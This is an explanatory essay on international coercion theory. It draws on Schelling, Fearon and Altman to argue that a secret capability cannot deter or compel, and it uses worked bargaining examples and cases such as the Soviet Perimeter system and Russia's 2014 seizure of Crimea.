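# Why coercion and deterrence require revealing the capability behind them

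## The basic terms of coercion and deterrence

In international politics, coercion means getting another party to choose what you want by threatening harm. A government that warns its neighbour against invading is using coercion, and so is one that cuts off its neighbour's fuel until the neighbour hands over a fugitive. Both threats depend on what the neighbour expects to happen, and a government can't weigh a danger it knows nothing about. The modern theory dates from the Cold War. Tami Davis Biddle's *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers and other practitioners, traces it to *Arms and Influence* (1966) by the American economist Thomas Schelling, who supplied most of the vocabulary still in use.

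### Brute force and the power to hurt

Schelling's chapter *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes two things an army can do. It can take and hold things by force, for example, by occupying a province, disarming a garrison or driving off an invader. Schelling calls this brute force, and whether it works depends on how strongly the other side can resist. An army can also cause pain, but pain alone gains it nothing. Burning a village, for example, doesn't give the army any more land. Revenge aside, the only point of hurting people is to make someone behave differently to avoid more pain, which requires that person to make a decision.

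His clearest example comes from unarmed combat. A policeman can knock a man unconscious, but then the man can't walk to jail. A "come-along" hold hurts if the man resists and eases while he complies, so he walks there himself. States face the same limit. Brute force can achieve only what requires no collaboration from the other side, and getting a treaty signed requires a good deal of collaboration.

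Brute force works when it is used, whereas the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because the victim is reacting to harm still to come and to the chance of avoiding it. Biddle points out that hostage-takers lose their leverage when they kill the hostage. Schelling's historical example is Mexico City in 1847. An American army captured the capital and, with very little brutality, traded it for everything Washington wanted from the war. The Americans did not have to say what they would do if Mexico refused, because the Mexican government knew that the same army had shelled Vera Cruz into submission.

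Violence "held in reserve" can still be in plain view, as it was at Mexico City. Schelling concedes, with some regret, that a state often has to do some of the hurting to get its message across, and he reads the atomic bombs of August 1945 that way. Destroying two industrial cities brought the United States a small military gain. In his account, the political target was the survivors in Tokyo, who now had to expect more attacks.

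A threat also has to leave the target a way to avoid the harm. He must know what the other side wants and believe that the harm depends on what he does. Schelling uses the term "assurance" for a believable promise that the threatened harm will not follow if the target complies. A man who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to give anything up. The target must also receive the threat. A bulldozer can push through an intersection whatever other people want, but an ordinary driver who insists on going first is threatening a collision that would damage both cars, so he needs the other driver to see him.

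### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from starting an action. Biddle's household example is a sign advertising a burglar alarm. The homeowner posts it and waits, leaving the next move to the burglar. Kennedy (1962) made a military threat of this kind in *Cuban Missile Crisis Address*, when he told Americans on television that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. He announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as an attack by the Soviet Union on the United States, and would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union.

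Kennedy was threatening punishment. A state can also deter by denial, which means convincing the other side that its attack would fail. The distinction matters when judging a particular weapon, because a good air defence can deter by denial while having almost no power to hurt anyone.

Compellence is a threat meant to make someone act, stop or give something up. Schelling coined the word, with an apology, because "coercion" also covered deterrence and English had nothing better. *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, describes landlords who have learned not to drag an unwanted tenant into the street. They turn off the water and electricity and let him decide how long to put up with it.

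President Truman did much the same to an ally in June 1945. French troops under Charles de Gaulle had occupied a piece of north-western Italy that France hoped to annex, and by Schelling's account they announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Throwing them out by force would have wrecked Allied unity. Truman instead told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. He was also prepared to go public, and in a June 6 telegram listed in the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1945), he asked Churchill to approve a press release on the French refusal to cooperate.

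De Gaulle's answer of June 8 is in the letter that his ambassador passed on, Bonnet (1945), *The French Ambassador (Bonnet) to President Truman*. De Gaulle denied that France had ever meant to oppose American troops by force and complained that the Allies were excluding the very soldiers who had captured the ground. But he promised satisfaction "in so far as that is possible for us" and said that a general would go to Allied headquarters the next morning to settle the matter. The target of the threat thus yielded while denying that there was anything to yield about, as governments under pressure often do. Truman did not need to prove that he could carry out the threat, because the French army already depended on American supplies.

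Schelling distinguishes deterrence from compellence by who has to move first. To deter, a state sets up its threat and waits, indefinitely if necessary, and punishes the other side only *if* it acts. To compel, a state usually has to start something itself and continue *until* the other side acts, so it needs a deadline and an action that it can bear to continue and is able to stop. It is also harder to assure the other side that compliance won't lead to further demands. "Stay where you are and I won't shoot" becomes more credible each day that nobody shoots, but "Move back a mile and I won't then ask for a second mile" has no such record to support it.

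In the Cuban crisis, Kennedy combined a deterrent warning with compellence. He ordered the navy to turn back ships carrying offensive weapons to the island, and he called for the Soviet Union to dismantle and withdraw the missiles under United Nations supervision before the quarantine could end. In an introduction to the text of Kennedy's *Radio and Television Report to the American People*, David Krugler writes that the crisis ended with an American commitment to leave Fidel Castro alone and an unpublished promise to take American missiles out of Turkey. The outcome therefore can't be credited to threats alone.

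Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds about 35 percent of the time. The success rate of deterrence is much harder to estimate, because a threat that works leaves no event to count, and nobody can be sure that the other side would otherwise have attacked.

### The bargaining range

The standard explanation of why a threat can produce a settlement, instead of being ignored or starting a fight, comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon began with the puzzle of why wars happen at all. Both sides lose something by fighting, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end should prefer a deal with the same result.

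Suppose states A and B dispute 100 units of something, such as territory. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each of them 5 units whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 45 units to each state (half of 100, minus 5). A will refuse any deal that gives it less than 45. B will also refuse any deal that leaves it with less than 45, so the most it will let A have is 55. Any split that gives A between 45 and 55 is better for both than fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range, and its width, 10 units, is the sum of the two sides' war costs.

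If the whole stake counts as 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of war are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the bargaining range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100, and a war would cost each $20. With even odds of winning, fighting is worth only $30 to each, which leaves far more room for a deal.

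The result assumes that the two sides can divide the stake, or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere, and that their leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon thinks both assumptions usually hold. He takes more seriously the problem that a deal may not last. If A is growing stronger, it cannot bind itself to keep honouring today's terms once it can demand better ones, so B may prefer to fight now, even though both governments see the situation clearly.

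The same arithmetic can be used to calculate the value of a weapon. Suppose A acquires one that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, and both governments know it. War is now worth 65 to A and 25 to B, and the range moves to between 65 and 75. A can expect about 20 units more than before without fighting.

### Private information, capability and resolve

All of this assumes that the two governments agree about the odds. Often they do not, because each has private information, meaning something it knows about its own strength or resolve that the other side does not. If each side in the even contest believes its own chance of winning is 60 percent, each insists on at least 55 of the 100 units. Their demands total 110, so the range disappears, although the true odds and costs have not changed. When the costs of war are low, very little optimism is enough to close the range. With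 costs of 5 each, it closes once both sides put their chances above 55 percent; with Fearon's costs of 20, both would have to put them above 70 percent.

Fearon's historical case is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army, which few outsiders had seen fight. The Tsar's government did not want a war in Asia, but it refused to make real concessions to a country it believed would not dare to attack.

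Fearon gives two reasons why Japan did not just tell Russia how strong it was. Russia had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of Japanese forces, since a weak Japan would have said the same thing. And explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Governments in general have motives to exaggerate their strength, to get a better deal, and motives to conceal it, to avoid making themselves vulnerable or losing the benefit of a first strike. Fearon proves formally that costless announcements of this kind do not help, but he says that nobody had yet worked out the theory of why states conceal capabilities, and he offers that part only as plausible. The usual way to make a claim of strength or resolve believable is a costly signal, an act that a weaker or less resolute state could not or would not copy.

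Private information can be about capability, which is what a state is able to do, or resolve, which is how willing it is to do it. In the model, capability affects *p*, the chance of winning, and resolve affects *c*, the costs of war, because Fearon measures those costs relative to how much a state cares about the stake. If B came to care so much about the stake that the same war felt like a cost of 1 unit instead of 5, B would hold out for 49 even though its capability had not changed, and the most A could get would fall from 55 to 51.

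In July 1914 Germany knew that Russia had an army but doubted Russia's resolve to use it. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but three days earlier the German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A threat works only if the target believes that whoever makes it has both the capability and the will to carry it out. Schelling illustrates this with a chemist from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who supplies anarchists with explosives. The London police leave him alone because he carries a bomb in his jacket and keeps his hand on the trigger. The chemist says that having the bomb is no protection by itself, and that he relies on "the belief those people have in my will to use the means". Schelling saw the same problem in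 American policy. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the same troops would defend France.

Schelling could concentrate on resolve because the capability was hardly in dispute. He wrote that everyone took it for granted that the United States could destroy a large part of Russia. The police likewise already knew about the chemist's explosives. In the reverse case, a state has the means and is willing to use them, but its adversary has never heard of them and still thinks the odds are even. What can the capability do for the state then?

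## Why a capability nobody knows of cannot deter or compel

A state can use a secret capability to win a war, but it can't use it to get its way by threatening war.

1. Coercion works by changing a choice that the target makes.
2. The target chooses according to what it believes will happen, whether or not it is right.
3. A capability that the target knows nothing about does not change what the target believes.

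If all three hold, the target does whatever it would have done had the capability never existed.

Coercion by definition works through the target's choice, and that choice depends on what the target believes. Schelling illustrates this with an episode from the early 1950s, when British and American diplomats tried to explain to Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister, what would happen to his country if he did not become more reasonable in its dispute with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The diplomats apparently could not tell whether he understood them, though he may have understood and refused. Schelling concludes that a threat can't work on someone who "cannot hear you, or cannot understand you, or cannot control himself".

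Some people make themselves hard to reach on purpose. A firm that hands its debts to a collection agency, for example, can no longer hear its debtors' pleas or threats, according to *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online selection from his 1960 book.

The best-known illustration of a secret deterrent is Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses to introduce the problem. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The Soviet ambassador tells the president about it only after a rogue American general has ordered such an attack. Dr. Strangelove, the president's adviser, points out that keeping the machine secret defeats its whole purpose. Green and Long observe that the machine did its military job of guaranteeing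 retaliation, and would have done it equally well if everyone had known about the machine.

The announcement would have had to reach and convince the rogue general, because he was the one deciding whether to attack. When the ambassador finally describes the machine, another American general, Buck Turgidson, dismisses it as "an obvious commie trick".

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades to bring the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. B-59 was carrying a nuclear torpedo. The Americans assumed that submarines of its type had none, so the torpedo gave them no reason to be more careful.

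### A worked example

Suppose state A has secretly acquired a weapon that gives it an 80 percent chance of winning a war against state B. B knows nothing about it and still thinks the odds are even. As before, they are disputing 100 units, and war would cost each of them 5.

A expects 75 from a war (80 minus 5), so it will accept nothing less. B thinks a war would bring it 45 (50 minus 5), so it will concede at most 55. No split satisfies both, so they fight. B had overestimated its prospects, since the war was worth only 15 to it (20 minus 5).

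If B had known about the weapon, it would have conceded anything up to 85, and both sides would have preferred any split giving A between 75 and 85 to fighting. At 80, for instance, each would have got 5 units more than it could expect from war. The weapon raises the value of fighting for A from 45 to 75, but while B doesn't know about it, A can gain that extra value only by fighting.

A deal can become possible even if B learns only part of the truth. If B puts A's chance of winning at *q* percent, it will concede up to *q* + 5. A wants at least 75, so an estimate of 70 percent is enough. In general, the two can settle if B underestimates A's chance by no more than their combined war costs, which here come to 10 points.

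Secrecy therefore doesn't always end in war. With costs of 20 each, as in Fearon's example, A would accept 60 and B would concede 70, so they could settle even though B's estimate was 30 points too low. But A would still do worse than it could, because B would concede no more than it would if A had no weapon. If B knew about the weapon, it would give up all 100 if it had to.

### Why A cannot simply say so

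Telling B about the weapon may not solve A's problem, because B may have no reason to believe it. Japan could not credibly claim to be strong in 1904, because a weak Japan would have made the same claim. Fearon shows that this problem is general.

In Fearon's model, one state decides how much of a disputed territory to seize, and the defender then gives in or fights. Only the defender knows how strong or determined it is. It can announce anything beforehand without penalty. If some announcement led the first state to seize less, the defender would make that announcement whether it was strong or weak. The first state can work this out, so it learns nothing from the announcement and seizes as much as it would have anyway.

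In the running example, A would gain by claiming to have the weapon even if it didn't, because B would concede up to 85 instead of 55 if it believed the claim. B can't tell whether A is lying, so the claim doesn't change B's estimate. A could make the claim more convincing by explaining how the weapon works, but B might use the explanation to defend itself.

A mediator, or a better way of exchanging offers, might get the truth out of A. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) covers every possible way of negotiating by using the revelation principle, a theorem from economics. For any outcome that a bargaining procedure can produce, there is a simple procedure that produces the same outcome and in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no simple procedure of this kind can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

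Fey and Ramsay found that the answer depends on what the secret is about. When states are unsure only of each other's costs of war, some procedures always avoid fighting. When they are unsure of each other's strength and war is cheap, every procedure carries some risk of war, as long as either side is free to reject the agreement. (They also show that a third country could secure peace by subsidising the settlement.)

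The two kinds of secret affect a settlement differently. Suppose everyone knows that the odds are even, and A's only secret is how much it minds fighting. A will accept an equal split without having to reveal the secret, because if A minds fighting at all, a war is worth less than 50 to it. If the secret is a weapon, an equal split won't satisfy an A that expects 75 from war, and 75 is a lot for B to hand over to an A that may have no weapon. The terms then have to depend on how strong A is, which only A can reveal.

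The political scientist Robert Trager thinks costless talk can convey more than Fearon's result suggests. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* argues that a threat over an important security interest may damage the whole relationship between two states, which gives a less resolute state a reason not to make threats it doesn't mean. In Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, talk conveys nothing when states bargain over only one issue, but a state bargaining over two or more can sometimes show which matters more to it.

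Both mechanisms concern what a state wants and intends, and it is less clear that they would help A prove it has a weapon. The fear of a breach could make A's claim slightly more credible, since falsely claiming a secret weapon might also damage relations with B. Having several issues to discuss seems less useful, because a weapon that improved A's odds would presumably improve them on every issue.

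### When the secret leaks, or the rival suspects one

The claim that a secret leaves the target's beliefs unchanged needs defending, because a secret can affect a rival in several ways without any announcement. For example, the rival's spies may discover it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines and kept quiet about it. Green and Long recount that a spy ring gave the secret away. Soviet planners then had reason to expect that they might lose those submarines in a war, although no American official had told them so. The tracking could therefore influence Soviet decisions, at least until the Soviets found ways to evade it.

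The capability was still officially secret, but the Soviets knew about it, which is what matters here. The Rising Powers Initiative's description of *Arms and Influence* credits Schelling with the view that reports from the adversary's own military intelligence are "our most important diplomatic communications". A government has good reason to trust its spies over a foreign ambassador, who would claim strength in any case, though it also has to consider that someone may have planted what the spies found. A leaked secret is probably more useful for deterrence than for compellence, because the rival may hold back of its own accord, but an owner unaware of the leak has no reason to base a demand on the weapon.

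A government may also fear weapons it has no specific evidence of, because it knows its rivals keep secrets and they sometimes say so. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, said there were "a lot of things in the budget that we don't talk about". Suppose B thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that A is hiding the weapon, and that the odds are even if A is not. B then puts A's overall chance of winning at 53 percent and will concede up to 58 units instead of 55.

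So suspicion gains A 3 units. But B would concede the same 3 units if A had no weapon, so the weapon itself adds nothing. To get 75 from suspicion alone, A would need B to think there was about a two-thirds chance that A had the weapon. Some governments deliberately encourage suspicion, as Israel does about its nuclear weapons.

### When only the owner's boldness shows

A secret weapon may also change how its owner behaves. Because of the weapon, A turns down an offer of 55 that a weaker state would accept, and perhaps moves troops to the border. If B sees this and gives way, the weapon has influenced B's decision even though B didn't know it existed.

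A secret capability leaves the target's beliefs unchanged only if it has no effect that the target can see. But even when a hidden weapon makes A more stubborn, B is responding to A's conduct, which would have had the same effect if A had no weapon. B may not even guess that a weapon is involved, and could easily attribute A's stubbornness to unusual resolve.

Such boldness is weaker evidence that A is strong if a weak A would copy it. A strong A loses nothing by demanding 75, because a war is worth 75 to it anyway. A weak A can get 55 by accepting B's best offer. If it demands 75 instead, it gets 75 when B gives in and a war worth 45 when B doesn't, so it does better on average by demanding 75 if B gives in more than one time in three. If B usually yielded to bold behaviour, weak states would therefore behave boldly too, and B could infer very little from it.

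B can therefore learn something about A's strength from A's boldness only if B resists often enough to scare off most bluffers, which means they will sometimes go to war. Fearon makes the same point about signals in general, and adds that a rising state may seek war to show others that it is stronger than they think.

### Perimeter

The most puzzling real case is Perimeter, a Soviet system known informally as the Dead Hand. It was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if an American strike had killed its leaders, yet Moscow kept this apparent deterrent secret.

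Blair (1993) made the system public and explained how it worked in a newspaper article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. In a crisis, the Soviet general staff would send a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlocked the country's nuclear missiles. If the station's instruments then lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, the equipment would compose a launch order and transmit it to communications rockets. The rockets would take off by themselves and, during a flight of about half an hour, broadcast the order to nuclear missiles across the Soviet Union.

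Accounts differ on how much the system left to people. In Blair's version, a small team at the radio station only had to carry out some mechanical procedures. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about Perimeter for *Wired*, said in an interview published by KPBS (2009) that the power to launch would pass to a junior official in a bunker.

The Soviets rehearsed the procedure on November 13, 1984. A communications rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both missiles, but the test looked unremarkable, and the United States did not learn from it that Perimeter existed.

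Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to David Hoffman in *West Hawaii Today* (2012). Valery Yarynich, the colonel who had perfected it, later told Hoffman that keeping it secret was utter stupidity, because it could deter only an adversary who knew about it. Yarynich also gave Blair some of the details that made the system public. George Shultz, who was secretary of state when Perimeter became operational, had known nothing about it. Even after it became public, he and the former CIA director James Woolsey thought it was a fantasy, according to the interviewer in the KPBS transcript. Thompson replied that people accepted it once they saw evidence.

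Thompson gave three reasons for the secrecy. The Soviet government was secretive by habit and had not even told its own arms negotiators. It also had reason to fear that the United States would find a way to disable or trick the system if it knew about it. And in his view the system's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. They believed they would have about ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate before they died if their radar showed what looked like an American attack. The radar might be wrong, and with Perimeter switched on they could wait, because retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed them.

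If Thompson is right about its purpose, Perimeter fits the argument well, because the people whose decision it was supposed to influence were in Moscow and knew about it. His account is a reconstruction from interviews, though, and the interviewer wondered how plausible it was. A wish to calm Soviet leaders also doesn't explain why Moscow didn't tell Washington about the system, so fear of American countermeasures has to explain that. The United States, by contrast, told the Soviets about the command post it kept in the air throughout the Cold War so that it could retaliate if Washington was destroyed.

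Whatever the reason for keeping Perimeter secret, it can't have deterred the Americans while they didn't know about it. If the prospect of retaliation held them back, it was retaliation by forces they already knew about.

### Belief without the capability

In 1959, a quarter of a century before Perimeter, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed to have something similar. He warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." Schelling, who tells the story, suspects that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles that could reach Washington at the time, but allows that the performance may have intimidated somebody.

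Suppose, in the running example, that A has no weapon but B is convinced that it does. B then thinks A has an 80 percent chance of winning, so B will concede up to 85, even though a war would be worth only 45 to A.

| | B thinks the odds are even | B thinks A has an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| **A has no weapon** | B concedes up to 55, A accepts 45 or more, and they can settle | B concedes up to 85, A accepts 45 or more, and they can settle |
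| **A has the weapon** | B concedes up to 55, A insists on at least 75, and they fight | B concedes up to 85, A insists on at least 75, and they can settle |

The most that B will concede depends entirely on what B believes. Whether the weapon exists affects only what A will hold out for and how a war would go. Even in the hard cases, therefore, belief in a capability coerces whether or not the capability exists. The belief can be vague or mistaken, and it can come from spies, general suspicion or the owner's behavior. But whoever makes the decision must hold it, and must also believe that the owner is willing to act. If B believes both, A can get as much as 85 units without fighting, even if the weapon is imaginary. If the weapon is real but B has never heard of it, the most A can get without fighting is 55.

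## Deciding between a threat and simply taking the gain

A secret weapon can't support a threat, but its owner can still use it to take something. The owner therefore first has to decide whether to reveal the weapon and demand a concession, or say nothing and seize what it wants. Seizing doesn't require convincing the rival of anything beforehand, so the owner can keep the secret at least until the operation starts, as China did when it moved troops into Korea unannounced in 1950.

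### How a fait accompli works

A fait accompli is a gain taken at once and without the other side's consent. The other side must then accept the loss or fight to reverse it. Dan Altman's *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018) illustrates this with an armed robber who meets a rich man holding his wallet. The robber could shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force, or demand it at gunpoint, which is coercion. He could also grab the wallet and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back.

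The grab resembles brute force in that the taker doesn't ask the victim to hand anything over. But the robber who grabs leaves the man able to fight and hopes he won't, so the method suits only limited aims. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, objects to the use of the term for imagined invasions of Taiwan or the Baltic states, because these would be conquests of whole countries, which have been very rare since 1945.

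Speed matters because a victim who sees the grab coming can send troops or call on allies. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand in small steps, quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing on how a seizure reverses the two sides' roles: "The former defender is now the potential challenger". The victim now has to compel the taker to withdraw, which is usually harder than deterring an attack, and it knows that any war would be one it chose to start.

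Defenders try to prevent such seizures by announcing red lines, meaning acts they say they will fight over. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats a crisis as a contest in which one side tries to seize things and the other tries to draw lines that stop it. A defender can also station a few soldiers as a tripwire, as the Western allies did in West Berlin. The soldiers need only be placed where the taker can't advance without attacking them, even if they would lose the fight. Altman thinks tripwires are often the best protection, but warns that deploying them can provoke the other side.

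Like the first state in Fearon's model, the taker has to guess how much the victim will tolerate losing. Suppose A has no secret weapon and the odds are even, so war is worth 45 of the 100 units to A. B's cost of war is equally likely to be 5 or 25, and A doesn't know which. B will tolerate losing up to 55 units if its cost is 5, and up to 75 if its cost is 25.

A can seize 55 without risking war. If it seizes 75, it has an even chance of keeping all 75 or getting a war worth 45 to it, which averages 60. A government that cares only about the average will seize 75 and accept the risk of war.

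### What the record of land grabs shows

To find out which method states use, Altman (2017), in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, counted two kinds of territorial gain since 1918. The first was the land grab, an attempt to take a small part of another state's territory and get away with it. The second was territory that a state ceded in response to a publicly declared threat. He left out attempts to conquer entire countries, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, because he classifies those as brute force.

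The article's totals run to 2016. *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), a report on the study in the magazine The National Interest, also gives Altman's figures from 1945 onward. Subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for the earlier period.

| Period | Seizures by fait accompli | Cessions after a public threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1918–1944 | 30 | 11 |
| 1945–2016 | 82 | 2 |
| **Total** | **112** | **13** |

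The total for seizures is somewhat inflated because Altman counted a victim's immediate attempt to retake the land as a separate land grab. The National Interest reports 28 such attempts. Excluding them leaves 84 distinct cases, still more than six for every successful public threat.

The table doesn't show that a given state would do better by seizing than by threatening. It counts gains but not failed threats, so it can't give a success rate for threats. It also leaves out threats made in private. States presumably seize the places that are easiest to seize, so seizure might have failed to take the territories that the thirteen threats obtained. Altman chose territory because it allowed a comparison within a single issue, but an army can occupy territory without the other side's consent, so a count of trade concessions or changes in foreign policy would probably look very different.

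Most land grabs do not lead to war. Altman found 36 seizures of islands between 1918 and 2018, including recaptures, and only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, provoked a war. Argentina's government had wrongly expected Britain to accept it. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the 36 cases.

The risk looks larger if one starts with the wars and asks how many began with a seizure. Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, and according to the New Books Network's summary, it argues that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. Seizures are much more common than wars, so even a small share of them can start many wars. Altman's reasons for studying the subject include the two occasions when nuclear powers have fought each other: China and the Soviet Union at Zhenbao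 Island in 1969, and India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999.

States also seem to have learned to choose safer targets. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, finds that before 1945 a state seeking conquest often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, states have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war, increasingly picking places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Seizures of small, undefended places have not declined, so Altman thinks the real constraint is on aggression likely to cause a war. Earlier scholars had attributed the decline of conquest to an international norm against changing borders by force.

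Not all of these seizures came from a government weighing a grab against a threat. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) argues that the material or ethnic value of the land explains few of the attempts since 1945. More often someone wanted to be seen seizing it, often for reasons tied to military officers' careers. The dissertation *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means* links land grabs to turmoil at home and finds that leaders who face both a high risk of overthrow and poor information make riskier grabs. The record is therefore better evidence that victims often let small losses stand than that the takers chose well.

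### Why take what a rival might concede?

If both governments can see that A could seize 5 units and keep them, B could hand them over without A having to seize them. Ahmer Tarar's *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) uses a formal model to explain why A might seize them anyway. War on the Rocks describes Tarar's explanation as a commitment problem, in which the two sides can't reach a bargain because at least one can't be relied on to keep it.

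A small example shows how a commitment problem can lead to a grab. (The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Tarar.) A and B each hold 50 units, and the odds in a war are even. Bad weather forces B to withdraw its garrison for a month from an area worth 5 units. If A moves in, it will hold 55, and B will not go to war over the loss.

B could promise to give A the 5 units later if A stays out. But when the garrison returns, A will have 50 units and could expect only 45 from a war, so B will have no reason to keep its promise. A expects this and takes the land while it can. Neither side has misjudged the other's strength, so sharing more information wouldn't help. An immediate transfer would solve the problem, but B may not want to give up land that A might have been too cautious to take.

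At Kargil, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the winter, and India fought to get them back. Altman suggests that China could similarly occupy posts in the Spratly Islands when they are evacuated for storms.

A secret weapon can also create a temporary opportunity, because the rival may eventually discover it and find a defence. *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, another dissertation, models seizures when the balance of power is changing. An owner that expects its advantage to fade has a reason to act early, and it can't trust a rival's promise to keep making concessions after the advantage is gone.

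### Crimea, 2014

Russia's seizure of Crimea from Ukraine illustrates how a fait accompli works. On February 22, 2014, after months of protests, the Ukrainian parliament removed President Viktor Yanukovych, who had fled Kyiv. Russia already had a naval base in Crimea, at Sevastopol, under an agreement with Ukraine. Before dawn on February 27, armed men in uniforms without insignia took over the regional parliament in Simferopol. The national parliament in Kyiv was still voting in a new government that day.

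Over the next few days the unmarked troops took control of airfields and surrounded Ukrainian bases. On March 4 President Vladimir Putin denied that they were Russian and called them local self-defence forces. The occupiers held a referendum on March 16, and Putin signed a treaty of annexation on March 18, nineteen days after the troops seized the first buildings. Ukraine ordered its remaining soldiers out on March 24. In April Putin acknowledged that Russian troops had taken part.

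As Altman observes, Moscow could have threatened to attack unless Kyiv gave up Crimea, but it did not try. An ultimatum would have given Ukraine time to reinforce its bases and look for outside support. It would also have required Ukrainian leaders to agree publicly to lose part of their country. By moving first, Russia needed them only to hold their fire. Ukrainian soldiers in a surrounded base could see that they would probably be the ones to start any battle.

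How much Russia tried to take also mattered. The National Interest judged in 2018 that Ukraine would almost certainly have fought if Russia had tried to take Kyiv instead of Crimea alone. Ukraine did fight when Russia tried to take Kyiv in February 2022.

Russia hid whose soldiers were seizing Crimea, which slowed the response and helped the seizure succeed, but it did not hide its strength. The Ukrainian government already knew that Russia's army was far stronger than its own, and on February 26, the day before the seizure, Putin had ordered a snap exercise involving about 150,000 troops, many of them in western Russia. This known strength made an attempt to retake Crimea look hopeless. It is hard to say how much the exercise contributed, because a government that new, with few combat-ready troops, might have held back anyway.

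Even a successful seizure may not settle the dispute. The National Interest's *South China Sea* points out that a victim can try to retake its land immediately or wait for a better moment. It treats Crimea as an example of highly valuable territory. Ukraine did not give up its claim to Crimea, and since 2022 it has repeatedly attacked Russian forces there.

### Keeping the gain requires showing strength

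When A has its secret weapon again, B still thinks the odds are even, so B will fight if a seizure leaves it with less than 45 units. A can take 55 units and keep them, but it could have done that without the weapon.

Suppose A uses the weapon to seize 80 units of land. B has 20 left and expects 45 from fighting, so it attacks. But A's true chance of winning is 80 percent, which makes the war worth only 15 to B. B would have accepted the loss if it had put A's chance at 75 percent or more. If A seizes between 55 and 85 units by surprise, it can keep them without a war only by correcting B's estimate. Altman similarly argues that a fait accompli needs no credibility to make the gain, but that credibility helps to keep it.

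Taking the gain in smaller pieces does not remove the limit. If A seizes 5 units at a time, B will still fight once the total passes 55, provided it keeps track. Smaller pieces help A only if B treats each loss as too small to fight over, or if each new position makes the next one easier to take.

Possession can raise the limit somewhat. If holding the ground visibly improves A's chance of winning by 10 points, because B would now have to attack prepared positions, B will tolerate a loss of 65 instead of 55. This increase comes from fortifications that B can see, and the hidden weapon still does not raise the limit.

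So seizing first only postpones the need to reveal the weapon. The delay may help A a lot, since B can't prepare a defence against something it hasn't heard of. It is also dangerous, because B may counterattack before it understands what it is facing, and the 28 immediate attempts at recapture in Altman's data suggest that victims often act quickly. What B learns from the seizure depends on how A carries it out. B has good reason to revise its estimate if the weapon visibly defeats a strong garrison, but if ordinary troops land on an empty island, B learns only that A was willing to land there.

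### Gains that only the victim can provide

Like brute force, a seizure can't obtain anything that needs the victim's cooperation. A robber can grab a wallet, but he needs the owner to tell him the code for the bank card. A useful test is whether the attacker has what he wants if the victim does nothing the next day. A seized island stays occupied, but the victim's embargo also stays in place, and captured engineers don't start working for the attacker.

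Destruction has the same limit. In 1981 Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor without demanding anything of Iraq. But the bombing couldn't stop Iraq from trying again elsewhere. To make the gain last, Israel would have needed either Iraq's continuing restraint or the ability to find and destroy every later attempt.

Many gains can be only partly seized. In Crimea, Russia could seize the land, the harbour and the bases, but not legal title, which Ukraine refused to sign away. The United Nations General Assembly voted 100 to 11 on March 27, 2014, to affirm Ukraine's borders. Russia also did not get most of Crimea's fresh water, which came through a canal from the Dnieper river that Ukraine closed in 2014. Russia reopened the canal only after its troops captured the land around the canal's source in 2022.

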